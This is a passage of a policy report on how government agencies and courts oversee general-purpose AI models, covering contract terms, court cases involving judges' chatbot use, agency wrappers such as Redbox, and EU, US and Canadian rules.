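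HHS went further in October 2026, saying in a public notice that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition while it prepared to choose among suppliers. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports the department's argument that only Claude could meet its needs because the department required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence. She thought the services it described, such as chat, drafting and summarizing, were too ordinary to justify skipping competition.

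Tillipman's reading is persuasive, though the notice doesn't specify exactly which agreements it would continue. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reports that the department had introduced ChatGPT a couple of months before Claude. In March, HHS had told employees to use the alternatives. It could evidently function without Claude, so its claim seems to reflect the inconvenience of switching more than any technical obstacle, which fits Tillipman's idea of behavioural lock-in. The planned competition will be a better test if HHS calculates the cost of switching instead of assuming it is too high.

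### The litigation

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026, striking down one supply-chain designation and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. In her earlier ruling, she had written that the directives appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for protected speech.

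The other designation remains in force. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

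For an agency planning its oversight, the legal outcome matters less than how much warning the agency gets. A political decision can remove a model faster than a supplier would normally retire one, so the agency needs its test cases and exported logs ready before it has any particular reason to stop using the model.

### Contract terms that keep leaving possible

A contract can lower the cost of leaving and give the agency rights to use while it stays. Four kinds of term bear directly on oversight:

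| Term | What the supplier should promise | What the agency could lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | Prompts, files and answers in a format other software can read, at no extra charge | Records of past decisions |
| Log access | The model version, settings and hidden instructions behind each answer | The means to reconstruct a decision |
| Notice of model changes | A warning before any change, with the old version available during testing | The basis for its approval |
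| Audit rights | Permission for the agency or an outside auditor to test the system and see relevant records | An independent check on the supplier's claims |

OMB memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against lock-in through terms on matters such as data portability, knowledge transfer and transparent pricing. Agencies should also secure the ability to test and monitor what they buy, and require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features or components. A careful agency would state in the contract that a new version of the model also requires notice, and would list the logs it wants.

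When GSA announced OpenAI's renewal, it said the agreement supported M-25-22 and included GSA's AI terms to help safeguard government data. The announcement gave details of the discount, eligibility and training, but not of log access, notice of model changes or audits. The agreement itself may cover them, but an agency should check before assuming that a central deal gives it the rights it needs.

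GSA has also proposed a standard contract clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. It would require systems to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, and would stop them from refusing lawful tasks because of the supplier's policies. This would give the government more control over what a model does, and would resolve in the government's favour the kind of disagreement that led to the ban on Anthropic. The clause would not help an applicant find out why a model had flagged them, because that depends on the logs.

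Even the largest buyers find these terms hard to settle. The Defense Department published a strategy for intellectual property in AI systems in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tensions between the department and developers by the end of 2025 over who owned what and how the department could use it.

An agency has more bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can choose any supplier without having to switch. Once staff have built their work around a model, the supplier knows roughly how hard it would be for the agency to leave. Tillipman therefore urged agencies to secure their terms during the promotional period and "build the capacity to walk away".

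Central purchasing may help agencies demand safeguards. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, argued that agencies lose leverage when they buy separately and end up with different terms. A small agency could hardly persuade OpenAI to rewrite a contract, but GSA negotiates for millions of employees. However, the new agreements promise suppliers no minimum revenue. Agencies can therefore leave easily, but they also offer suppliers less in return for costly concessions such as keeping an old model version running.

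### Who would enforce the contract

A right to audit is of little use if the agency has nobody to do the audit. The Washington Times (2026) reports GAO's findings on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. The IRS's procurement office, which handles AI contracts, lost 40% of its staff in the spring of 2025. The chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left. The research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

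Meanwhile, the agency had far more AI to oversee, with 126 uses by June 2025, 49 of them operational, compared with 10 projects in 2022. Some employees left so suddenly that their colleagues didn't know how to continue the work. The IRS didn't know whether some projects were active, paused or cancelled.

GAO concluded that the cuts had significantly affected the IRS's capacity to use and oversee AI. The agency acknowledged the changes and said it remained committed to meeting federal standards. GAO did not identify a contract right that the IRS failed to use, and the agency used many kinds of AI besides general-purpose models. But an office that doesn't know whether a project is running is unlikely to notice that its supplier has changed the model.

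An agency with few specialists should prefer contract terms that take effect without anyone having to invoke them. For example, a contract can require the supplier to send each day's logs automatically to the agency's own storage, which protects the audit trail even if the contract manager has left. If the contract only entitles the agency to request its logs, somebody has to remember to ask before the supplier deletes them.

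## Judges' use of chatbots

Many judges use chatbots that their courts never bought, so no contract gives the court a right to the logs. However, judgments are normally public, reasoned and signed by a judge, so outsiders can use a single document to see how well all three safeguards worked. Rulings and court rules are direct evidence of how judges use general-purpose models, but only an analogy for replacing specialized AI with them, because judges in the courts described here mostly used chatbots alongside specialized tools.

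### Specialized tools in Argentina

The Buenos Aires prosecutor's office launched Prometea in 2017 to automate routine work, mainly on traffic violations and simple legal opinions, and judges have used it too. Its developers trained it on 300,000 scanned court documents. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina*, Prometea handles about half of the office's ordinary workload. The office now processes about 490 cases a month, up from 130, and cases that need a trial take 38 days instead of 167.

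Prosecutors must review what Prometea produces, but they don't have to declare that they used it. A driver who receives an opinion drafted with Prometea may have no reason to ask about the software. Officials had approved all 33 rulings that Prometea suggested. That figure is as hard to interpret as a low rate of edits by Nevada's referees.

In the Patagonian province of Río Negro, the judiciary's own programmers built a tool for cases in which the government sues over unpaid taxes. The tool checks the debtor's details and the amount claimed, looks for bankruptcy or inheritance proceedings, and prepares a ruling for the judge to sign. Processing a file used to take about an hour and now takes about three minutes. In the first half of 2026, the province's administrative courts used the tool for 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings, or 79%, up from 56% a year earlier (BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026)).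 At 57 minutes saved per ruling, the courts saved about 3,300 hours.

Somebody can later look up the answer to each of these checks, such as whether the debtor was bankrupt. The figures don't show how often the tool was wrong or how often a judge refused to sign, but the judiciary could at least count the rulings because they all came out of one system. It couldn't count rulings for which judges used a chatbot in a browser.

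The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that individual Argentine judges use ChatGPT to draft decisions and analyse case law. This hasn't displaced the Río Negro tool, whose share of rulings is still growing. Judges seem to use chatbots for work that the specialized tools were never built to do, such as drafting the reasons in a contested case. A court that allows this keeps its existing safeguards, but it may have none for the new use.

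La Pampa, another province, has tried something in between. The case-law office of its top court built Genaro, a tool that judges use through a ChatGPT account. A judge uploads a ruling and gets comments on the clarity of the writing, based on the court's drafting guide. Genaro can't assess whether a ruling's citations are adequate. Its restrictions also apply only within Genaro, so a judge with a ChatGPT account can still ask the ordinary chatbot anything.

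### Cartagena: a judge who printed the conversation

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla García of Cartagena, Colombia, decided an appeal about an autistic child's health care. The child's mother had used a tutela, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to try to get the health insurer to waive its fees and pay for travel to therapy. She had won before another judge, and Padilla upheld that decision, relying on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that involved the same insurer.

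He then added four questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers. He asked whether autistic children were exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether charging the fees was a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. All four answers supported the family. Padilla wrote that he wanted to save drafting time, after checking ChatGPT's answers, and was not replacing his own decision. He cited as his legal basis a 2022 law on technology in court proceedings, which covers matters such as virtual hearings and never mentions AI.

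Because Padilla printed the questions, Juan David Gutiérrez, a researcher associated with the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá, could put them to ChatGPT himself. He published the replies and suggested that the judge had altered the answers to suit his ruling. ChatGPT can answer the same question differently, so only a saved copy of the original conversation could show whether the judge changed anything.

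María Lorena Flórez Rojas, of the University of Groningen, objected that Padilla had overlooked research tools that work with Colombian legal databases. Cartagena is therefore the closest of these cases to a switch, because Padilla used a general-purpose model for a task that specialized software could have done. Nobody had to approve the change, and it became known only because he chose to report it.

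### What Colombia's Constitutional Court required

The Constitutional Court reviewed the case at the national ombudsman's request and ruled on it in August 2024, in decision T-323. It ordered the judiciary's governing body, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (Higher Council of the Judiciary), to circulate the decision to every court in the country. According to the council's guide to T-323, the Court wanted to know whether a judge or ChatGPT had decided the case, and whether the reasons were genuine or a product of the model's errors and biases.

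The Court held that Padilla had not violated the right to due process because he had stated his position, identified the relevant law and precedent, and resolved the case before he consulted ChatGPT. If an AI system had made the decision without a judge's own assessment, the ruling would have been invalid. According to Herrera's *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System*, the Court also partly upheld the earlier decisions and ordered the insurer to waive all fees and widen its transport coverage.

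The finding about timing is the weakest part of the decision. According to the guide, the Court relied on the sequence of steps in Padilla's ruling, but a judge who had asked ChatGPT first could have written the ruling in the same order. Nothing suggests that Padilla did so. A record of when he wrote each part would still have been better evidence than the order of the paragraphs.

Even printing the whole exchange did not fully satisfy the Court's standard of transparency. Under T-323, a judge who uses AI must:

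- tell the parties
- show that they know how to use such tools properly, for example through training
- describe what the tool can and cannot do
- explain the use clearly and completely
- disclose the data used and its place in the decision
- explain why using the tool was necessary and suitable

Padilla also fell short on responsibility because he included information from ChatGPT that was not entirely accurate. He did protect the family's privacy by giving ChatGPT no personal data.

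The Court allowed judges to ask descriptive questions of a chatbot that nobody has designed or authorized for Colombian law, but not to ask it how to resolve a case. This rule forbids Padilla's question about whether judges should grant such tutelas. His question about earlier Constitutional Court decisions is harder to classify. It is factual, but a lower-court judge who learns that the Constitutional Court has always sided with the patient also learns how to decide the case.

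The Court also doubted that a general chatbot would save time, because a judge must explain the context to it and then verify every answer. It encouraged the judiciary to build its own platform specialized in Colombian law, whereas the usual switch is from specialized AI to general-purpose models.

### Esquel: one leftover sentence

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The prosecution relied on footage from neighbourhood security cameras and on an expert who compared the man and his car with the images. The defence appealed, arguing among other things that police had not properly documented how they collected the footage, and that the date on the expert's report differed from the examination date the defence had been given.

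The appeal judges found a sentence on the line above the section of the ruling that rejected these objections. It translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Their decision, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), annulled the conviction that October and ordered a new trial. Neither the defence nor the prosecution had based an argument on the sentence, although both had studied the ruling for the appeal.

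Judge Carina Estefanía, who gave the first opinion, concluded that the trial judge had used a generative AI assistant on a central question and had probably delegated the decision to it. He had not disclosed this, so the appeal judges didn't know which assistant he had used or what he had asked it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* (2025), which collects press reports, names ChatGPT, but the appeal ruling doesn't confirm this. Estefanía acknowledged that without the leftover sentence, the appeal judges would never have discovered that he had used AI.

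The sentence proves that the judge signed a ruling he had not properly proofread. It is weaker evidence that he delegated the decision. The word "re-edited" suggests that he may have given the assistant an earlier version of the section. In that case, the reasoning could have been his own and the assistant might only have tidied it. But the assistant may have written the earlier version too, and the prompts would have shown who wrote it.

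Estefanía also inferred a breach of confidentiality, because the section named people involved in the trial and Chubut's rules require anonymization. The inference is plausible, since the text was supposedly ready to paste, but the judge could have added the names afterwards. Again, only the conversation with the chatbot would show which happened.

### The top court reverses the annulment

The prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reinstated the conviction for the time being. The court held in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that breaking the province's AI rules does not by itself invalidate a ruling. A court may annul a ruling only if the irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused one of the parties concrete harm. The Superior Tribunal sent the case to a new appeal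 panel to decide the defendant's original complaints.

They argued mainly that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, not how the judge arrived at them. Judges read articles, look up precedents and discuss ideas with other people, and nobody expects them to list these sources. Their deliberations are secret, which protects their independence. A judge must therefore give logical reasons that others can check, but need not document the tools used to prepare them.

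This approach has practical advantages. Annulling a ruling with sound reasons because of how it was prepared would put the defendant and the victims through another trial. It would also allow a losing party to search any ruling for machine-like phrasing and demand a new trial.

However, consulting a chatbot is only partly like consulting a book or a colleague. An article about criminal procedure doesn't discuss the particular case, while a chatbot can write a complete answer to the defendant's own objections. It can also write a plausible justification for either outcome, so an appeal court that reads only the justification can't tell whether the judge weighed the evidence.

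The court also reaffirmed that human control must be "real, critical" and happen before the judge issues the ruling. Chubut's rules bind its judges, and the court opened an ethics investigation after the annulment, according to the AI Incident Database. But if judges don't have to document what they used, an investigator may have little to examine beyond the judge's own account and any surviving chat history.

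Neither Colombia's Constitutional Court nor Chubut's top court was willing to invalidate a ruling over poor disclosure of chatbot use. They differ on whether judges must disclose that use at all, which only Colombia's court requires. Colombia's approach seems better for oversight, since it informs the parties without making every incomplete disclosure a reason for a new trial. It depends on some other penalty, such as discipline, for judges who stay silent.

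### Sources that nobody could find

In another Argentine case, a family court in Olavarría refused to set fees requested by an official curator in proceedings about a person's legal capacity. Its reasons relied mainly on legal scholarship and earlier cases that the appeal court in Azul could not find, either through the departmental library or by asking the family court itself (Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI*).

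The appeal judges inferred that somebody had misused AI, though they had no log or leftover chatbot text to prove it. They annulled the family court's decision without needing that proof, because untraceable sources were an essential part of its reasoning and the court had therefore failed in its duty to give proper legal grounds. Relying on such sources would probably justify annulment even under Chubut's stricter test, because a party can't effectively answer a precedent that doesn't exist.

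Estefanía looked for earlier examples while writing the Esquel opinion. She mentioned an American case in which the federal judge Julien Neals had to replace a ruling because of false citations. She found more cases involving lawyers. In Rosario, a lawyer cited an invented precedent and attributed it to the court he was addressing. The opposing side and the judge can both check a lawyer's citations, but if a judge cites an invented precedent, the ruling stands unless the losing party notices and appeals.

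A criminal court in Colombia prematurely gave the parties access to a signed draft containing testimony, legal analysis and conclusions about the defendant's guilt. The defence asked for the judge to be removed for prejudging the case. The court replied that it had uploaded the file by mistake and that the decision was not final. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, the country's Supreme Court found passages showing that someone had used generative AI to structure the analysis of the evidence. It moved the case to another judge because the draft raised reasonable doubts about neutrality, but left the earlier stages of the trial intact.

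The table compares how the use of AI came to light in the four cases with the most detail.

| Case | Who revealed or noticed it | Record of AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena | The judge | Questions and answers printed in the ruling | Ruling valid, disclosure incomplete |
| Esquel | Appeal judges | One leftover sentence | Annulled, then annulment reversed |
| Olavarría | Appeal judges looking for the cited sources | None; the judges inferred it | Annulled |
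| Colombian criminal trial | Supreme Court, after the defence objected to the draft | Signs of AI in a draft uploaded by mistake | Case moved to another judge |

Nobody discovered the use of AI in these cases from a court's own logs. In every case except Cartagena, it came to light only because someone made a visible mistake and a higher court read the document for another reason.

### Rules for judges

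Colombia has the most detailed of the rules considered here. Four months after T-323, the judiciary's governing body issued the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), which sorts permitted uses by how much care they need:

| Use of AI | Condition |
|---|---|
| Writing letters, organizing agendas, translating, comparing texts | General duties |
| Finding case law, transcribing hearings, drafting procedural orders, improving the wording of decisions | Detailed review of the results |
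| Simulating possible decisions, summarizing facts and testimony, helping with the reasons for a decision | Special attention to transparency, accountability and privacy |
| Any other use of generative AI | Only with tools the council provides or authorizes |

Judges must not use AI to assess evidence, make value judgements or solve legal problems. This prohibition is hard to reconcile with letting them use AI to summarize testimony, because a summary that leaves out a witness's hesitation affects how the judge assesses that witness.

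The disclosure rules are much closer to an audit trail. When AI contributes to a decision on the substance of a case, the judge must record the tool, the model, the company behind it, the date, the purpose and the prompts. The judge must also mark any text copied from the tool, for example with quotation marks or italics. The appeal judges in Esquel could have answered most of their questions from such a record.

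If a judge asks a chatbot for a summary, reads it and then writes the ruling in their own words, the note would include the prompt but no marked text, because nothing was copied. The summary would be missing from the file even if it was wrong. The safeguard also depends on judges following the rule, and city employees in Washington State appear to have ignored their labelling rule.

The council tells judges to avoid the free versions of general chatbots and, before using generative AI, to consider whether a safer or more reliable type of tool could do the job. Court administrators who buy AI must avoid depending on one supplier and give priority to suppliers that permit audits. These are sensible precautions against lock-in, but a judge with a personal account can bypass the purchasing process.

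Argentina has no national law on AI in court proceedings, so its provinces have written their own rules, all of which forbid judges to delegate decisions. San Juan also requires staff to obtain permission and complete training before they use any AI tool, and can discipline those who don't comply. Río Negro, which based its protocol partly on British guidance for judges, limits generative AI to tasks the user understands well enough to verify.

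Chubut's rules are mandatory, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Guidelines for the Ethical and Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They require trained staff to check everything a model generates before it enters a case. But the general directives that Estefanía quoted contain no explicit duty to disclose the use of AI. She derived one from broader principles of transparency and supervision, and the province's top court later rejected that reading. A court that wants disclosure should therefore make it an explicit, separate duty and specify what happens if a judge ignores it.

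In October 2026, La Pampa's top court ordered judges and officials to identify documents they prepare with AI, verify the information and protect confidential data, as El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. Spain has concentrated on the choice of software. *Resumen de la Instrucción 2/2026* (Delgado Martín, 2026) explains which systems its new instruction permits judges to use and for what purposes.

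Ivana Feldfeber, who runs the Argentine organization DataGénero, considers such guidelines necessary but too vague. They may require staff to anonymize information, for example, without including instructions for doing it safely. Feldfeber has an interest in the matter, because DataGénero makes AymurAI, a specialized tool that removes names and addresses from rulings before publication. Still, the tool illustrates her point, because it includes steps that a guideline on anonymization leaves to the judge. It proposes replacements, a court employee accepts or rejects each one, and the employee can add anything the tool missed.

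### How many judges use AI

The Colombian council surveyed the judiciary's staff in July 2024, before it issued its rules. About 30% of respondents had used AI in their work, mostly commercial and free versions of generative AI. Almost 92% wanted guidelines.

These figures don't show how many judges used AI, because the survey also covered other court employees. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, while some who used it may not have admitted it. The survey is more than two years old, and use has probably grown since. But it shows that the free chatbots the council soon told judges to avoid were already common in its courts.

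Surveys matter because the known cases are a poor guide to how judges use chatbots. Those cases come mainly from judges who disclosed their use, like Padilla, or who made a mistake that others could see. A judge who quietly uses a chatbot and deletes any phrases that would reveal it won't appear among them, however good or bad the ruling is.

Suppose judges in one country use chatbots without disclosure in 10,000 rulings a year and leave a telltale phrase in one of every 1,000. Ten rulings would then contain such a phrase, and if a higher court closely reads one ruling in ten, the public would learn of about one case. The result would be the same if judges used chatbots in only 100 rulings but left a phrase in one of every ten. The public therefore can't tell from a single scandal whether chatbot use is common but careful or rare but careless.

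The known cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to detect. A librarian can confirm that a cited precedent does not exist, but a ruling that gives too little weight to a witness looks the same whether the cause was a tired judge or a faulty summary. Invented citations could therefore become rarer as models improve, while misjudgments like this continue unnoticed.

A court system could get better evidence by checking the citations in a random sample of rulings, as the Azul judges did for a single case. It wouldn't need to know which judges had used AI or ask them to admit it. If a sample of 300 rulings contained no invented sources, the rule of thumb used for chatbot tests would put the share of rulings with invented sources below about 1%. Omissions would take far more work to find, because experienced judges would have to reread whole case files, and they might still disagree about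 what the first judge should have mentioned.

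## Legal duties and system designs that carry safeguards across a switch

Court rules on chatbots are procedural safeguards, because a judge with a personal account can ignore them. An office that runs its own software can build some of the same rules into a wrapper around the model, so that staff can't skip them through haste or forgetfulness. Laws can also require such features, although the EU has postponed its most relevant duties until December 2027. British and American agencies have published direct evidence of what their wrappers record. But these agencies introduced general-purpose models for work that staff had mostly done by hand, so the evidence applies only by analogy to replacing a specialized tool.

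### What a wrapper can enforce

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office needs a summary of an application and a draft letter. A well-built wrapper could handle the request like this:

1. The caseworker signs in with a work account, which ties the request to a named person.
2. They choose a task from a short menu, such as summarizing medical letters, instead of typing into an empty box.
3. The wrapper adds fixed instructions, for example to give a page number for every fact.
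4. It fetches the application and the current benefit rules from approved sources.
5. It sends all this to a particular version of a model that the office has tested.
6. It saves what it sent and what came back in storage that the office controls.
7. It holds the letter until an official with the right authority approves it.

Most of these steps are ordinary code, which a tester can try to get around before launch. The fixed instructions are weaker because they work only if the model follows them. If an applicant's nationality must not affect the summary, the wrapper should delete that field before sending the file, rather than just tell the model to disregard it. Even then, a medical letter may mention where the applicant was born.

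The approval step also doesn't guarantee that an official reads the letter, because the software requires only a click before releasing it. The software can at least keep the draft hidden until the official has opened the file and entered a provisional view.

A wrapper protects only the work that goes through it. A caseworker who finds it slow can copy the application into a public chatbot, as the child protection worker in Victoria did with a court report. The office therefore has to block the alternatives or make the wrapper more convenient to use.

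A wrapper also makes it easier to change models, as the FDA's Elsa showed, because the office can keep the same sign-in, menu and log.

### Redbox and its successor

Redbox was a British government AI assistant built by the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT, and Redbox gave civil servants an approved way to use similar models with sensitive documents. In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime minister's office, and was gaining about 150 a week, according to the record DSIT published that April.

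The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) took the open-source code and developed its own version, which it described in the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT*, a record published in October 2025. The two records show how differently departments can build on the same code:

| Feature | DSIT's Redbox | DBT's version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Users chose from versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini | Claude 3 Sonnet |
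| Tasks | Whatever users wanted | Summaries, searches and questions about documents |
| Sources | Text and files that users supplied | Users' files, GOV.UK and Wikipedia, with citations |
| Records | Kept for 30 days, closed even to administrators | A copy of every interaction, open to staff with permission and a valid reason |
| Checking | Left to the user | Left to the user, with citations to help |

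DSIT's team deliberately provided "the thinnest possible wrapper", because detailed built-in instructions had worked for some tasks and confused users on others. This was a reasonable choice for a tool meant to help with speeches and rough notes, but it meant that Redbox enforced few of the steps above. According to the record's entry on performance, Redbox existed to provide access to models, not to evaluate them, and had passed the team's own testing. The team usually released a new version more than once a week.

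The 30-day limit protected privacy but would have been far too short for decisions about people. If an office sends a refusal two weeks after a model summarizes the file, and the applicant has 90 days to appeal, the summary has to be kept for at least 104 days. DSIT told users not to upload personal information, so Redbox wasn't supposed to handle such cases, but this was only a rule in its terms and conditions.

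The incubator retired the Redbox code in December 2025. The minister Ian Murray told a parliamentary committee in a letter that DSIT had closed several internal pilots, some of them "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports the letter but doesn't name the platforms that staff moved to. Microsoft Copilot is a plausible guess because DSIT had been evaluating it alongside Redbox, but nothing published confirms this.

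Redbox already ran on general-purpose models, so its closure did not replace specialized AI with general-purpose AI. Staff could still lose the features built around those models: storage in Britain, a reminder under every answer to check for errors, and a choice of models. Redbox kept little of an audit trail, so they had little to lose there. The public could lose a register entry, because Redbox had its own and the British rules exempt some everyday uses of Copilot.

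DBT kept its version and renamed it DBT Assist. Users now choose from purpose-built tools instead of starting with a blank chat, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). One tool checks the argument and evidence in advice to ministers, and another gathers information about companies from internal databases. Answers cite the page they came from. The post, published on the department's own blog, quotes a satisfied policy adviser but gives no error rates, so it describes the design without showing how well it works.

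DBT thus moved its general-purpose assistant partway back towards specialized tools. DSIT's decisions show this pattern less clearly. It kept developing Consult, which analyses consultation responses, and Extract, which digitizes old planning documents. But it closed a chatbot for Citizens Advice staff and a support tool for pharmacists, which also had narrow purposes.

### Shared platforms in the US government

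GSA, which negotiates AI prices for federal agencies, also runs USAi, a platform that lets them use models from several companies. Employees can use its chatbot, and agencies can connect their own software to the same models. Whitman (2025), in *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, describes a console where an agency can run the same tests on several models, compare the answers and export the results for an auditor. This could save a small agency much of the cost of building its own test system, but the agency would still need test cases from its own work.

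Whitman's strategy also promises detailed telemetry, meaning automatic measurements of model usage, connections from other software and system performance. These would show that a benefits office had sent twice as many requests as usual. To reconstruct a single refusal, however, the office would need the text of the request and the answer, and the strategy does not commit to keeping either. An agency should settle who will keep the conversations before it joins a shared platform, since everyone may otherwise assume that somebody else is doing so.

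The Department of Homeland Security built its own internal chatbot, DHSChat, and opened it to headquarters staff in December 2024. The same question about stored conversations applies to it. Keeping a chatbot inside an agency's network protects the information staff type into it, but doesn't by itself give an applicant or a court any record to examine.

### Who has to comply with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

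The provider must build in the logging and oversight features. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for deployers, under which a benefits office would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them
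- check that the system is in the EU's database, and not use it otherwise
- tell applicants that it is using the system in decisions about them

Together these cover all three safeguards, but the duty to keep logs has gaps. An office whose staff use a supplier's website may control very few logs and so have little to keep. Six months may also be too short if an appeal takes a year.

General-purpose products complicate the division of duties, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier that markets a product as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is providing a high-risk system. The supplier then has the provider's duties, and the benefits office has only the deployer's. Excluding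 high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't change this if the supplier's advertising promotes them.

If the supplier has clearly excluded high-risk uses and the office goes ahead anyway, the office becomes the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires the original supplier to hand over technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. So the same exclusion can leave an office responsible for the system without the supplier's help. Another part of the article requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but a supplier that doesn't want its model used for benefits can decline the contract.

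Few councils could take on a provider's work, which includes showing that the system meets the Act's requirements before using it. The office should therefore find out whether using a product would make the council a provider before staff start using it. Staff can also change the council's role without any new software, by using a product differently. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that applying a system in a new context can move it into the high-risk category, and that this is harder to detect when the system has no single intended purpose. For example, a caseworker who has used a chatbot to polish letters changes the context by prompting it to judge applications.

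An office might argue that an official still makes every decision. This argument works better under the American rules, where AI that isn't the "principal basis" for a decision falls outside the high-impact category. It wouldn't work in Europe, according to Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The EU's approach is better suited to decisions drafted by AI, because an official can approve a draft without adding much.

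Systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task are still exempt, and an office might describe a summary as preparation. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which probably include a model asked to judge whether an applicant seems honest. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that EU lawmakers rejected a proposal to let providers use the exemption without registering. Outsiders should therefore be able to see which providers have claimed it.

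The guidelines are a draft for consultation and will not be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Dates that reward an early switch

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in the national bodies that would supervise compliance. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but the Omnibus now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding.

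Some of the Act already applies. Since August 2026, for instance, providers of new chatbots have had to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The Omnibus also lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an office can't repeat the kind of comparison that exposed the faults in Amsterdam's Smart Check.

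The transition rule matters most to an office planning a switch. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, a high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The 2030 date was already in the original Act, in a provision on systems already in use, although Cooley lists it as a new deadline for public authorities in general.

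Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring tool in November 2027. The new system would be in service before the rules applied, so the office could have until August 2030 to comply. If it waited until January 2028, the new system would have to comply from its first day. Switching two months earlier could postpone the duties by more than two and a half years, which gives the office a reason to launch before it has finished testing.

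The advantage may not last, because an office using a commercial model will probably have to accept a new version before 2030. If putting a new model behind the same wrapper is a significant design change, which is open to argument, the first forced update would end the exemption.

Delay matters because agencies tend to build oversight when a law requires it. The six German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed described well-established governance only where the law mandated it, as for data protection. Only one could name a body in their organization with formal authority over AI. Until December 2027, a European agency that wants a log of its model's work mostly has to insist on one itself.

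### American and Canadian duties

The American rules took effect sooner but are easier to change, because they come from a White House memorandum, OMB M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025. It sets minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. Agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. They had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these requirements.

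An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, which lets outsiders see which high-impact use lacks which protection. If an agency decides that a use isn't high-impact, none of the practices apply, so the quality of those decisions matters more than the number of waivers.

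An agency can turn the memorandum into a series of required steps, as GSA has done. As Whitman describes the procedure, a team reviews every request to use AI. A high-impact use needs an impact statement, a plan for independent evaluation and results from real-world tests before launch, and GSA must register it again every year. Annual registration gives officials a regular chance to notice that a tool has changed, but a supplier may replace the tool's model several times between registrations.

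Canada deals with changes more directly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The department must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. Replacing a score with a written recommendation clearly changes the system's functions, so a formal switch should trigger a new assessment. A caseworker's undisclosed use of a chatbot would not trigger a review in any country unless somebody noticed it.

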